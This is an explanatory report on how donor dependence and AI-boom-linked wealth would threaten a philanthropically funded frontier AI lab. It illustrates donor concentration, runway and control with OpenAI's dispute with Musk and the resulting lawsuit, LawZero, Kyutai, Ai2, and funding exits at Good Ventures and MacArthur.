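# Donor dependence and boom-linked wealth as risks for a philanthropically funded frontier AI lab

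## How donated money would reach a frontier lab

A frontier lab trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training such models takes huge quantities of specialised chips and electricity. A lab could in principle pay for these with donations, as OpenAI did in its first years, when Elon Musk was its most prominent donor. It would then owe no return to investors, but its survival would depend on its donors being willing and able to keep giving.

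People want a philanthropically funded frontier lab mostly because they worry about what commercial pressure does to research. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had a $500 billion valuation to justify, moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still took most of the company's computing power. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, complained more broadly that companies pour money into AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, because "that's where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026). In June 2025 he started LawZero, a Montreal lab that said it had chosen to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government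 pressures" (LawZero, 2025).

As of late 2026, no leading AI developer relies on donations. Venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies have funded the AI race so far, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Customers now pay a growing share of the cost. Anthropic, for example, earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Evidence on how a donation-funded frontier lab would fare therefore has to come from smaller labs, OpenAI's past and other fields that depend on grants.

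### The forms a gift can take

If a donor wants to give a lab $100 million, the form of the gift determines who can still stop the money and when the lab can safely start making plans that depend on it.

Large gifts often begin as a pledge, which may or may not be legally binding. Until the transfer, the $100 million remains the donor's property. The donor can change their mind, lose the money, or die and leave the decision to heirs. Unless a court would enforce the pledge, the lab can't count on the money until it arrives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. About a year later, after a public backlash, Brockman was reportedly not going to complete the gift (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, citing the New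 York Times). A lab that had hired people on the strength of such a pledge would face a budget shortfall.

A one-off cash gift is much safer. Once the bank has transferred the money, the donor ordinarily can't stop it, and the lab can count on the full amount immediately. If the donor later goes bankrupt, however, the people who wind up the estate may demand past gifts back, which lawyers call a clawback. The lab also can't count on a second gift. If the donor gives shares instead of cash, the lab doesn't know how much it has received until it sells them.

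Foundations commonly pay a large grant in instalments, say $25 million a year for four years, with each payment due after the lab has reported on its progress. The foundation can withhold what it has not yet paid if the lab misses a condition, and some agreements let it stop for other reasons too. The lab can count on the money it has already received, but later instalments depend on the contract and the foundation's finances. Grants may also restrict the money to one purpose, in which case it does little for the rest of the lab's budget. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit lab in Seattle, about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud-computing credits to turn a Google weather model into a tool for projecting climate change.

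An endowment takes the donor out of later decisions. The donor gives the $100 million to the lab, or to trustees, who invest it and release a small part each year, typically 4 or 5 percent. After that, only the trustees can slow the payments, though bad investments can shrink the fund. The lab can plan on $4–5 million a year more or less indefinitely, but it can't spend the full $100 million on this year's bills.

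With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives the $100 million to a sponsoring charity, which holds it in an account. The donor then recommends when and where the charity should grant it. The donor cannot take the money back for private use, but the lab has not yet received anything. The donor can still recommend another recipient or none, and the sponsor has the legal right to refuse the donor's recommendation. US law has long set no deadline for paying out these accounts. For the lab, money in a donor-advised fund is therefore about as firm as a pledge from someone who has already set the money aside for charity, and the lab can count on it only once the sponsor pays.

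The donor might also buy shares. This funds the lab only if the lab is a company or owns one, and only if the company issues new shares, because money paid for existing shares goes to whoever sells them. Once the sale closes, the buyer cannot ask for the money back, but owns lab equity (shares, or rights to shares, in a company that develops frontier AI), which carries a claim on future profits and usually some votes. A company can limit or remove the votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, strategic partners hold a class of shares with minimal voting rights, while a single share that the seven co-founders direct carries 50.1 percent of the vote on key matters. The claim on profits is harder to remove, and it brings back some of the commercial interest that donations were supposed to keep out.

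### Runway and donor concentration

Runway is how long an organisation can pay its costs from its reserves if income stops or falls. As a formula, it is the reserves divided by the yearly gap between costs and whatever income remains. Donor concentration is the degree to which an organisation's income comes from one or a few givers, and the usual way to put a number on it is the Herfindahl index, which economists also use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Take each donor's share of income, square it, and add up the squares:

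H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A lab with one donor scores 1. A lab with one 70 percent donor and three 10 percent donors scores 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. A lab with ten equal donors scores 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. The reciprocal of the score is easier to picture because it gives the equivalent number of equal donors, which is about 1.9 for the lab with four donors.

Suppose both labs spend $100 million a year, receive gifts that exactly cover it, and have $100 million in the bank. If the 70 percent donor leaves, the gap is $70 million a year and the savings last 17 months. If one of the ten equal donors leaves, the gap is $10 million a year and the savings last ten years, which is ample time to find another donor.

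The index doesn't account for donors losing money at the same time, which is an important omission for an AI lab. If seven of the ten equal donors hold their wealth in AI company shares, a fall in those shares would make all seven poorer at once. Counting them as a single source gives an index of 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, the same as for the lab with one dominant donor.

Commercial labs also have concentrated revenue. The Korea Times reported that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many of its large clients could cut their spending at will. That concentration is a concern, but it is far below 70 percent.

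### Why a frontier lab is more exposed than an ordinary charity

A food bank that loses its main donor can cut its costs by opening on fewer days. A frontier lab has much less room to cut costs when its income falls.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute (the chips, data centres and power behind its models) and other infrastructure in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reported from the company's prospectus. A gift-funded lab might sell nothing and so avoid the cost of serving customers, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the total, or about $33 million a day. An endowment that paid out 5 percent a year would need to hold nearly $240 billion to cover that. If charities hold sums that large at all, they probably hold them as shares in AI companies, as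 the OpenAI Foundation does.

The costs also grow quickly. The $8.95 billion was up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, and Anthropic's compute bill in 2025 was about three times that of 2024. If costs triple smoothly over a year, a reserve that would last twelve months at today's rate of spending lasts about eight. A donor who covers 70 percent of the budget this year and gives the same amount next year will cover only 23 percent, so total giving has to triple too if donations are to keep covering the same share of the budget.

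Labs also sign contracts that reserve computing capacity years ahead, and they often owe the money whether or not they use it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, in International Business Times UK, cites a September Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic can sign such contracts partly because it has large reserves. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand. That is about a quarter of the $518 billion, and revenue has to supply the rest. A lab that relied on yearly gifts and signed a ten-year contract would owe money that no donor had committed to give.

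### Labs that live on gifts today

LawZero is the closest current test of donor funding for a frontier lab. Bengio launched it with about $30 million and some 15 staff. In Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), he said he expected the money to pay for the basic research for about 18 months, which means it would last until December 2026. A Gates Foundation grant brought the total above $35 million by late August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In September 2026, three months before the original money was due to run out, Canada and Germany announced much larger joint funding. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes LawZero as having "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero's own announcement (2026) says "up to" C$300 million and gives no schedule of payments.

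If most of that money arrives, two governments will supply most of the income of LawZero, which chose its legal form partly to keep governments at a distance. This may well turn out fine, but it shows how quickly a single large commitment can concentrate a varied donor base. LawZero's private backers include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the chip maker Nvidia, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation is a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, though LawZero does not specify what kind of account Tallinn uses. Nvidia's capacity to give depends on the AI boom.

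Kyutai, in Paris, has three backers: Xavier Niel, who founded the French telecoms company Free, Rodolphe Saadé, who heads the shipping group CMA CGM, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In 2023 they promised €300 million by 2027. If each gave a third, the Herfindahl index for its funding would be 0.33. *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine* (Filloux, 2024) reported about twenty employees, and Kyutai now has about thirty researchers. In the summer of 2026 it opened a commercial arm, Kyutai Transfer, to sell consulting and training, according to *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* (Paquette, 2026), published by l'Informé, in which Niel holds shares. A spokeswoman said the income would help sustain the research. The donors' promise is nearing its end, which may partly explain the timing.

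Ai2 is older and shows what can happen after a founding donor dies. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014 and funded it, and his estate continued to do so after his death. Allen also left instructions for a new foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion and is now Ai2's main backer. The fund prefers applied AI to costly model-building and is replacing yearly funding with grants for particular proposals, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Several senior researchers left for Microsoft in 2026, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Ai2's open language model, OLMo. Ai2 does not publish its annual budget. *開源AI在美國涼了！*, by 陳 for a Taiwanese financial site, reported that Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, conceded that a nonprofit can hardly compete at the frontier on philanthropic money.

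Spending figures support Hilf's point. At Anthropic's rate of spending on training, research and internal use, everything LawZero had raised by August 2025 would last about a day, and the full C$300 million about a week. Kyutai's €300 million would last about ten days, and the entire capital of Ai2's main backer about three months. These labs do useful work at their own scale, but none of them could pay for a frontier training programme with what its donors have promised.

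A frontier lab that secured donated funding could still lose it in three ways. A donor who supplies most of the income can use that position to take control, or can withdraw, and the change at Ai2 suggests that funding can move elsewhere without a quarrel. A donor's fortune can vanish almost overnight, leaving pledges unpaid and sometimes putting past gifts at risk. And if the donors' wealth depends on the value of AI companies, a fall in AI share prices shrinks all their fortunes at once, even if the lab has many donors.

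## How one donor gains control, and what happened at OpenAI

A donor who supplies most of a lab's income can have power over it without any contractual right to give orders. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an outside party gains power over an organisation when the organisation badly needs what the party supplies, the party is free to decide who gets it, and few others could supply it.

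A donor who covers 70 percent of an AI lab's budget can influence its research, because the donor can stop giving for any reason or none and very few people could replace gifts of that size. The lab also badly needs electricity to train models, but the electricity company has little say in what the lab researches because it usually can't cut off a customer who pays the bill.

A donor can also depend on the lab. One who has staked their reputation on it, or whose own company uses its research, loses something by leaving, so the lab can refuse their demands more easily than those of a donor who regards it as a minor interest.

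### What it costs to say no

Suppose a lab spends $500 million a year and receives the same amount in gifts. One donor gives 70 percent, or $350 million, and the lab has $250 million in reserve. The donor asks for two board seats and a veto over the research budget. If the lab refuses and the donor stops giving, its reserves will cover the $350 million annual shortfall for about 8.6 months.

Whether the lab can afford to refuse depends on how quickly it can replace the donor. If that takes six months, the lab uses $175 million of its $250 million and has $75 million left. If it takes 18 months, the lab needs $525 million (1.5 × $350 million), more than double what it has. To make the $250 million last that long, it would have to cut its annual budget by 37 percent, to about $317 million, on the day the donor left. A lab that has signed long contracts for computing capacity may not be able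 to do that.

Eighteen months is an assumption, and it may be optimistic, because other donors will want to know why the biggest one left, and the best researchers may accept offers elsewhere while the lab looks for money. The directors understand this as well as the donor does. They may decide that giving the donor two board seats is better than taking the risk, and then the donor never has to mention the money.

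### Control without a threat

Much of a donor's influence works through ordinary arrangements that don't look like threats. Several examples from OpenAI's early years are known because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the organisation made its old emails and private notes public.

A board seat gives the donor a vote on the budget and on who runs the lab. It also gives the donor early knowledge of the lab's plans, which matters if the donor has a competing business. Musk co-chaired OpenAI's first board with Sam Altman, now its chief executive. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed Musk at the 2026 trial on how he had reconciled his duties to OpenAI with his roles at Tesla and his brain-implant company, Neuralink, both of which invest heavily in AI.

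A donor can influence a lab's work without a vote by earmarking gifts. If a donor will pay only for robotics, the lab does more robotics than it otherwise would. Musk paid the rent on OpenAI's offices. Rent is a fairly harmless thing to earmark, but it meant that the staff could lose their offices if OpenAI quarreled with him.

A donor who gives in instalments can stop giving before each new payment. Musk's main gifts to OpenAI came in quarterly payments of $5 million, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw, 2026). He could therefore end most of his support by not sending the next payment.

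A donor may also send engineers to work inside the lab, where they can learn what it is doing, or borrow the lab's staff. OpenAI claims in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk asked it in early 2017 to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driving system. Four researchers, including OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, spent significant time on it. Another of the four, Andrej Karpathy, then left to join Tesla. Savitt also showed the jury an email in which Musk told a Neuralink executive that he had no problem with Neuralink approaching OpenAI's staff. Musk replied that people should be free to work where they like, Bloomberg reported. An employer can't object to that in principle, but it is harder for a lab to complain about poaching by a donor who pays its rent.

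Self-censorship is the hardest channel to detect, because managers act before the donor has asked for anything. They might drop a project that could annoy the donor, or leave an awkward plan out of a progress report, and outsiders would normally never know. In OpenAI's case, outsiders learned some of what managers wrote privately while reassuring Musk, their largest donor, because his lawyers obtained Brockman's notes during the lawsuit.

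### What Musk gave, and when he stopped

When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2025) told the court, citing its tax filings, that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. That is about 13 percent of the amount it announced.

Accounts differ on who pledged the $1 billion. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) describes a group pledge by wealthy backers, including Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Bloomberg reported that Musk himself committed up to $1 billion, and Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, said the same in remarks that Fortune (2026) published. The original announcement referred to donors in the plural, which fits Semafor's account better. In either case, most of the money was never donated.

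Musk himself contributed about $38 million. He had claimed $100 million in a 2023 post on X, but on the witness stand he gave the lower figure "in strict monetary terms" and said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

Some sources say Musk's giving ended in 2017 and others say 2020 because they are describing different payments. In the ruling published on FindLaw, the judge separated his $5 million quarterly gifts from the $12.7 million he paid for office space. The quarterly gifts, made in 2016 and 2017, came to about $25 million. The rent payments began in September 2016 and continued for more than two years after Musk left the board, with the last made on 14 September 2020.

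Musk's share of the total also depends on the date. Over the five years to 2020 it was about 29 percent, but in notes from November 2017, Brockman recorded Musk complaining that he hadn't expected to be "70% of the cash contributions". That is almost the same donor concentration as at the lab in the worked example. If the 70 percent was right, OpenAI had received about $40 million by then, including about $28 million from Musk. Other donors would have given about $12 million before the break with Musk and more than $80 million between the break and 2020. The estimate is rough because it rests on a remark in Brockman's notes, but it suggests that OpenAI could replace Musk's donations at their 2017 level.

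OpenAI could not have financed its growth with the gifts it was receiving. According to the same notes, it needed up to $150 million for 2018, more than all the gifts it received in five years.

### The fight over the for-profit

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's costs were tiny by today's standards. It had 55 staff and about 600 of the graphics chips used for training. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever asked for 5,000 chips, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million a year to run. He also warned that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought human-level AI might need less than $10 billion in total hardware spending.

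The founders concluded that donors would not supply billions and began to discuss a for-profit company. Musk took part, and on 15 September he registered one under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. The founders argued over who would control the company. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his go-between with OpenAI, wrote in a message on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent. DW reported that Altman testified that an early figure from Musk had been 90 percent.

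Musk gave the jury a milder account, testifying that his majority stake would have shrunk quickly as new investors came in, according to Bloomberg. Under the plan the founders discussed, he would have appointed four members of a twelve-person board, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever one each. His four appointees would still have outvoted the other three until the remaining five seats were filled.

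OpenAI told the court that Musk stopped significant funding in August 2017, during the talks. On 20 September, after the other founders had voiced concerns about his terms, Musk emailed them that this was "the final straw". He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would no longer fund it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

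In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis passed on what Musk would regard as a commitment: two more board seats for him, a promise by Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a period, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. This resembles the bargain in the worked example quite closely. A donor who provided about 70 percent of the income had stopped giving, and board seats were among his conditions for resuming. OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever considered the terms but never accepted them.

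OpenAI could refuse partly because it found another donor. According to OpenAI's own account of the dispute, Musk withheld his money in the middle of the talks, and Hoffman stepped in to pay for salaries and operations. Musk's quarterly gifts had been worth $20 million a year, which one wealthy friend could replace at short notice. The lab in the worked example would need a donor who could give $350 million a year. At Anthropic's current spending on training and research, the $38 million Musk gave in total would last a little over a day.

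The founders then looked for other ways to raise money. OpenAI says that in January 2018 Musk supported a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new digital currency, but that within weeks he changed his mind and declared OpenAI to be on a path to certain failure against Google. He proposed instead that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", a phrase the judge quoted. Sources told Semafor that he also proposed to take control of OpenAI and run it himself. The other founders turned him down, and he resigned from the board on 20 February 2018, though he agreed to keep donating and advising.

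OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. Four months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, more than seven times all the gifts OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020. In return Microsoft got rights to as much as $20 billion of the subsidiary's profits, became OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing, and gained the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year. In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He had his own reasons for saying so, but the problem fits Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, because OpenAI had replaced its dependence on a donor with dependence on a company that supplied both its money and its computers.

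### Why he stopped giving

OpenAI says Musk wanted control and left when he couldn't have it. In its 2026 account, the company claims he told the other founders that he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before, and that he needed a majority stake partly because he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Khosla, an OpenAI investor with an interest in that view, told Fortune that Musk reneged "because he wanted to be in control, as far as I can tell". Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us" and put the organisation in a very difficult position, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

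Musk says he stopped because he no longer trusted the people he was funding. In the September 2017 email he worried that he was "just being a fool" who gave them free money to create a startup. He later testified that he had started to suspect he was being swindled, and that the others had gone back on what they had agreed because they wanted as many shares as possible. Quartz reported that he acknowledged knowing about early talks on a for-profit, but said Altman had assured him no conversion would happen.

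The documents support parts of both accounts. Notes of a September 2017 call record Musk saying that OpenAI had to move from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something", so he did not insist that it remain a nonprofit. (A B-corp is a company that pursues a public benefit as well as profit.) His proposal to attach OpenAI to a car company he ran also makes his concern for the charity look weaker.

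Brockman's notes, however, give Musk good reason to feel misled. In September 2017 Brockman called the negotiations "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November he wrote that he and Sutskever truly wanted the B-corp, and that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and converted three months later, "then it was a lie". By 2026 Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI replies that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. It says Brockman and Sutskever were still open to the nonprofit if it could raise enough money, that Musk and his staff knew their preference, and that they turned down his terms because accepting them and then converting would have been deceptive.

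The assurances are probably the closest thing in the record to self-censorship. Altman sent his assurance the day after Musk made his funding conditional on a commitment, and Brockman privately doubted his own within weeks. Both may have meant what they wrote at the time. But people who need a donor's money have a reason to tell him what he wants to hear, so a dominant donor may end up with worse information about the lab than a minor one. Musk had a board seat and a trusted go-between and had made most of the cash contributions, yet he says he did not learn the full extent of OpenAI's plans until 2023.

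OpenAI lost its main source of donations during a dispute about control, and the effect on its finances would have been much the same whether he was ambitious, betrayed or both.

### Musk v. OpenAI

A lawsuit can give a donor leverage long after the last gift. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the for-profit conversion, and award up to $134 billion in damages to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to himself. He had founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. In 2025 he made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI rejected it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

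His central claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal arrangement in which the recipient must use property for a stated charitable purpose. He said he had attached terms requiring OpenAI to publish its technology openly and remain a nonprofit.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue. He had given through Y Combinator's charitable arm, YC.org, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and those organizations owned the money by the time they passed it on. OpenAI also argued that the gifts had carried no restrictions. Its tax returns and audited accounts had reported none, and Musk had access to them and raised no objection.

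Gonzalez Rogers rejected the first argument in January 2026. The funds had given to OpenAI on Musk's advice, and she held that giving through an intermediary did not take away his right to enforce the terms of his gift. She left the second argument for trial. Only a gift for a specific purpose, rather than for a charity's general purposes, can create a trust that the donor can enforce, and the evidence on whether Musk had attached his two terms was in dispute. At least on this court's reading of California law, a large donor to a lab may therefore keep some power even over money given through an intermediary. Unclear gift terms make the problem worse, because the donor and the lab may remember them differently years later.

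At the end of the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk was claiming "perpetual rights over OpenAI" based on donations he had made years before. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the conversion to a bank robbery and said it was no defense that the robbers had left most of the money behind. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) covers both speeches.

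The jury never ruled on Musk's allegations. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members found that he had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that he had filed in August 2024, and that the cut-off dates for the harm he alleged ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk had argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a further Microsoft investment removed the limits on investors' profits. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

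Savitt called the finding "a substantive one" because he believed Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The judge had already hinted that an appeal would be hard to win, Fortune (2026) reported. The appeal that xAI filed in July 2026 is in a separate trade-secret case (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Unless an appeals court revives Musk's own suit, no court will decide whether his gifts came with enforceable conditions.

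### The public support test

US tax law discourages charities from relying on one donor. It treats a charity as a private foundation unless the charity qualifies for a more favourable status, usually public charity. Private foundations pay a tax on their investment income and face strict limits on dealings with their main donors, and their donors generally get less generous tax deductions. A lab that runs on donations would therefore want to be a public charity, and the usual way to qualify is to pass the public support test.

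To pass the public support test, a charity must get at least one third of its total support from the public over five years, the current one and the four before it. A donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total, and the rules generally treat close relatives and businesses the donor controls as the same donor. A charity below one third can still pass an alternative test if at least 10 percent of its support is public and it can show, from facts such as its fundraising efforts and the make-up of its board, that it serves the public and seeks its support.

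Over five years, the lab in the worked example receives $2.5 billion in gifts, with $1.75 billion from its main donor and $75 million from each of ten others. The lab can count at most 2 percent of the total, or $50 million, from each donor. It can therefore count $550 million from the eleven donors, which is 22 percent of the total. That is too little to pass the main test but enough to try the alternative one.

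However, the test is a poor guide to who has power over the lab. If the eleven donors each gave an equal share of about $227 million, the lab would be in a much stronger position against any single donor, but it could still count only $50 million from each, and the result would again be 22 percent. To pass the main test with large donors alone, the lab would need at least 17 of them, each giving 2 percent or more.

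The test does little to detect some dominant donors. Government grants count in full, so a lab that got 70 percent of its money from one ministry would pass easily. Gifts from most other public charities also count in full, and the sponsors of donor-advised funds are public charities. The tax authorities have long treated a grant from such a fund as the sponsor's money, although in 2017 they raised the possibility of attributing it to the original donor. Musk gave to OpenAI through a donor-advised fund. A donor who gives this way can supply most of a lab's income while the lab's tax return shows broad public support.

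### Does relying on one source harm a nonprofit?

Decades of research on concentrated income in nonprofits give less cause for alarm than OpenAI's story might suggest. Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater, in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009), followed US nonprofits through more than a decade of tax returns and found that those with more evenly mixed income had steadier revenue from year to year. Grace Chikoto and Daniel Neely, in *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (2014), used US tax data to study growth and found that nonprofits with more concentrated income tended to grow faster. These results are compatible, because an organisation that concentrates on one kind of income may get very good at raising it but suffer more when that income falls.

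ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager pooled 296 estimates from 40 such studies in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019). On average, nonprofits with more varied income were in slightly better financial health. This suggests that diversifying for its own sake gives a typical charity little protection.

These findings apply only loosely to a frontier lab. The studies generally measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, but they apply it to kinds of income, such as donations, fees and investment returns. A charity with ten thousand small donors and no other income scores 1, the highest possible concentration, and so does a charity funded entirely by one billionaire's donations. Carroll and Stater's result doesn't distinguish between the two. Tax returns also contain little information about control. If a charity gives its main donor three board seats and keeps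 the funding, its revenue looks stable. The studies also compare organisations that chose their own mix of income, so some of the difference may reflect what kind of charity can attract varied funding.

In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007), William Foster and Gail Fine studied 144 US nonprofits founded since 1970 that had grown to at least $50 million in annual revenue. Most had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of funder. This offers only limited encouragement to a lab that hopes to grow quickly, because one type of funder may still mean hundreds of separate funders. The study also covered only organisations that succeeded, so it left out nonprofits that relied on one source and collapsed.

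### The case for one committed donor

A lab that needs $350 million for a new cluster of chips can get a decision faster from one donor than from 35 donors giving $10 million each. Each of the 35 would have their own lawyers, reporting requirements and opinions about what it should do, and persuading them all would take much of the lab's leaders' time. Many small, conflicting demands can also distort a research programme as much as one large demand.

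OpenAI's founders found it hard to recruit other donors. In the November 2017 notes, Musk described his failed efforts to interest other wealthy people. He had tried hard to persuade Bill Gates, who never visited the office, and the website listed backers who had contributed nothing. He predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI wanted $10 billion. Musk's early money and name had also helped OpenAI get started. He told the jury that there would have been no OpenAI without him, and OpenAI, which he was suing, has publicly thanked him for his early contributions.

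The best argument for relying on one donor is that someone with no investors to answer to can patiently pay for ten years of research that produces nothing saleable. A particular donor may not be that patient. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk emailed Sutskever that it was important to achieve "something significant in the next 6 to 9 months" to show that the organisation was for real. Sutskever replied that they could manage a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a result that changed the field would take longer. Musk's quarterly gifts ended about a year and a half later.

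## Donors who leave, and whether a pledge can be enforced

Musk stopped paying OpenAI during a fight over control. Other donors leave without any quarrel or loss of wealth. They may lose interest in the work or worry that it will hurt their reputation. A foundation may review its strategy and choose another field. When a donor dies, whoever takes over the fortune may have other plans. The warning grantees get ranges from years to almost none.

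### Good Ventures drops some causes

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gives mainly through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose staff research and recommend grants. In June 2024 Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation would leave a handful of areas and would not, by default, enter new ones in the near term. He said the areas it was leaving accounted for "less than 5%" of annual grantmaking.

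Good Ventures said that working on so many causes had "stretched us too thin", and that it wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in more. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. A grantee could therefore have lost its funding even if the people who assessed its work thought very highly of it.

A small share of a donor's budget can be a large share of a grantee's. Five percent of a $600 million annual giving budget is $30 million, enough to keep several small organisations going. According to a reply in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, Good Ventures had paid for much of the recent work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates at the research group Rethink Priorities. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities had no secure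 funding for its other wild-animal and invertebrate projects. It had raised some money for research on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences), but had no long-term commitments for that work.

It is unclear how much notice grantees got. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas or organisations they were dropping, as noted in the question that opened the thread. In October 2025, about 15 months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds. This partial reversal is much more useful to a research group that still has its specialists than to one that has let them go.

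Some people suspected that reputation mattered more in the exits than the official explanation suggested. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Moskovitz's worries had gradually limited Open Philanthropy to grants that clearly carried little reputational risk. Both his account and the foundation's could be true, since a controversial grantee takes more of a donor's time and attention than a popular one. Donors who leave for this reason probably give the least notice, because every further payment adds to the embarrassment. Brockman's reported retreat from his political pledge fits this pattern.

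Open Philanthropy also had a donor concentration problem, and it responded by looking for other donors to advise. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes this as a long-held ambition that Open Philanthropy had begun to carry out at scale. Good Ventures remained its main funder.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest in the United States, had funded work on reducing nuclear risks since the 1980s. Between 2015 and 2020 it gave the field just over $100 million, or about $17 million a year. By one estimate, its departure roughly halved philanthropic funding for nuclear security.

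MacArthur's stated reason for winding down its nuclear security programme was a midpoint assessment, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The programme was one of the foundation's "big bets", which are large, time-limited and assessed halfway through. The foundation made the decision at the end of 2020 and announced it in February 2021. It then spent about $30 million more on 52 final grants, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*. Some of this money supported core organisations in the field while they looked for other funders.

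MacArthur made its last grant decisions in June 2022, 16 months after the announcement, and its *Nuclear Challenges* page gave 2024 as the year all the projects would finish. Grantees therefore had roughly three years from the announcement to the end of the last funded work. Funding also fell in steps, from about $17 million a year to about $10 million and then to nothing.

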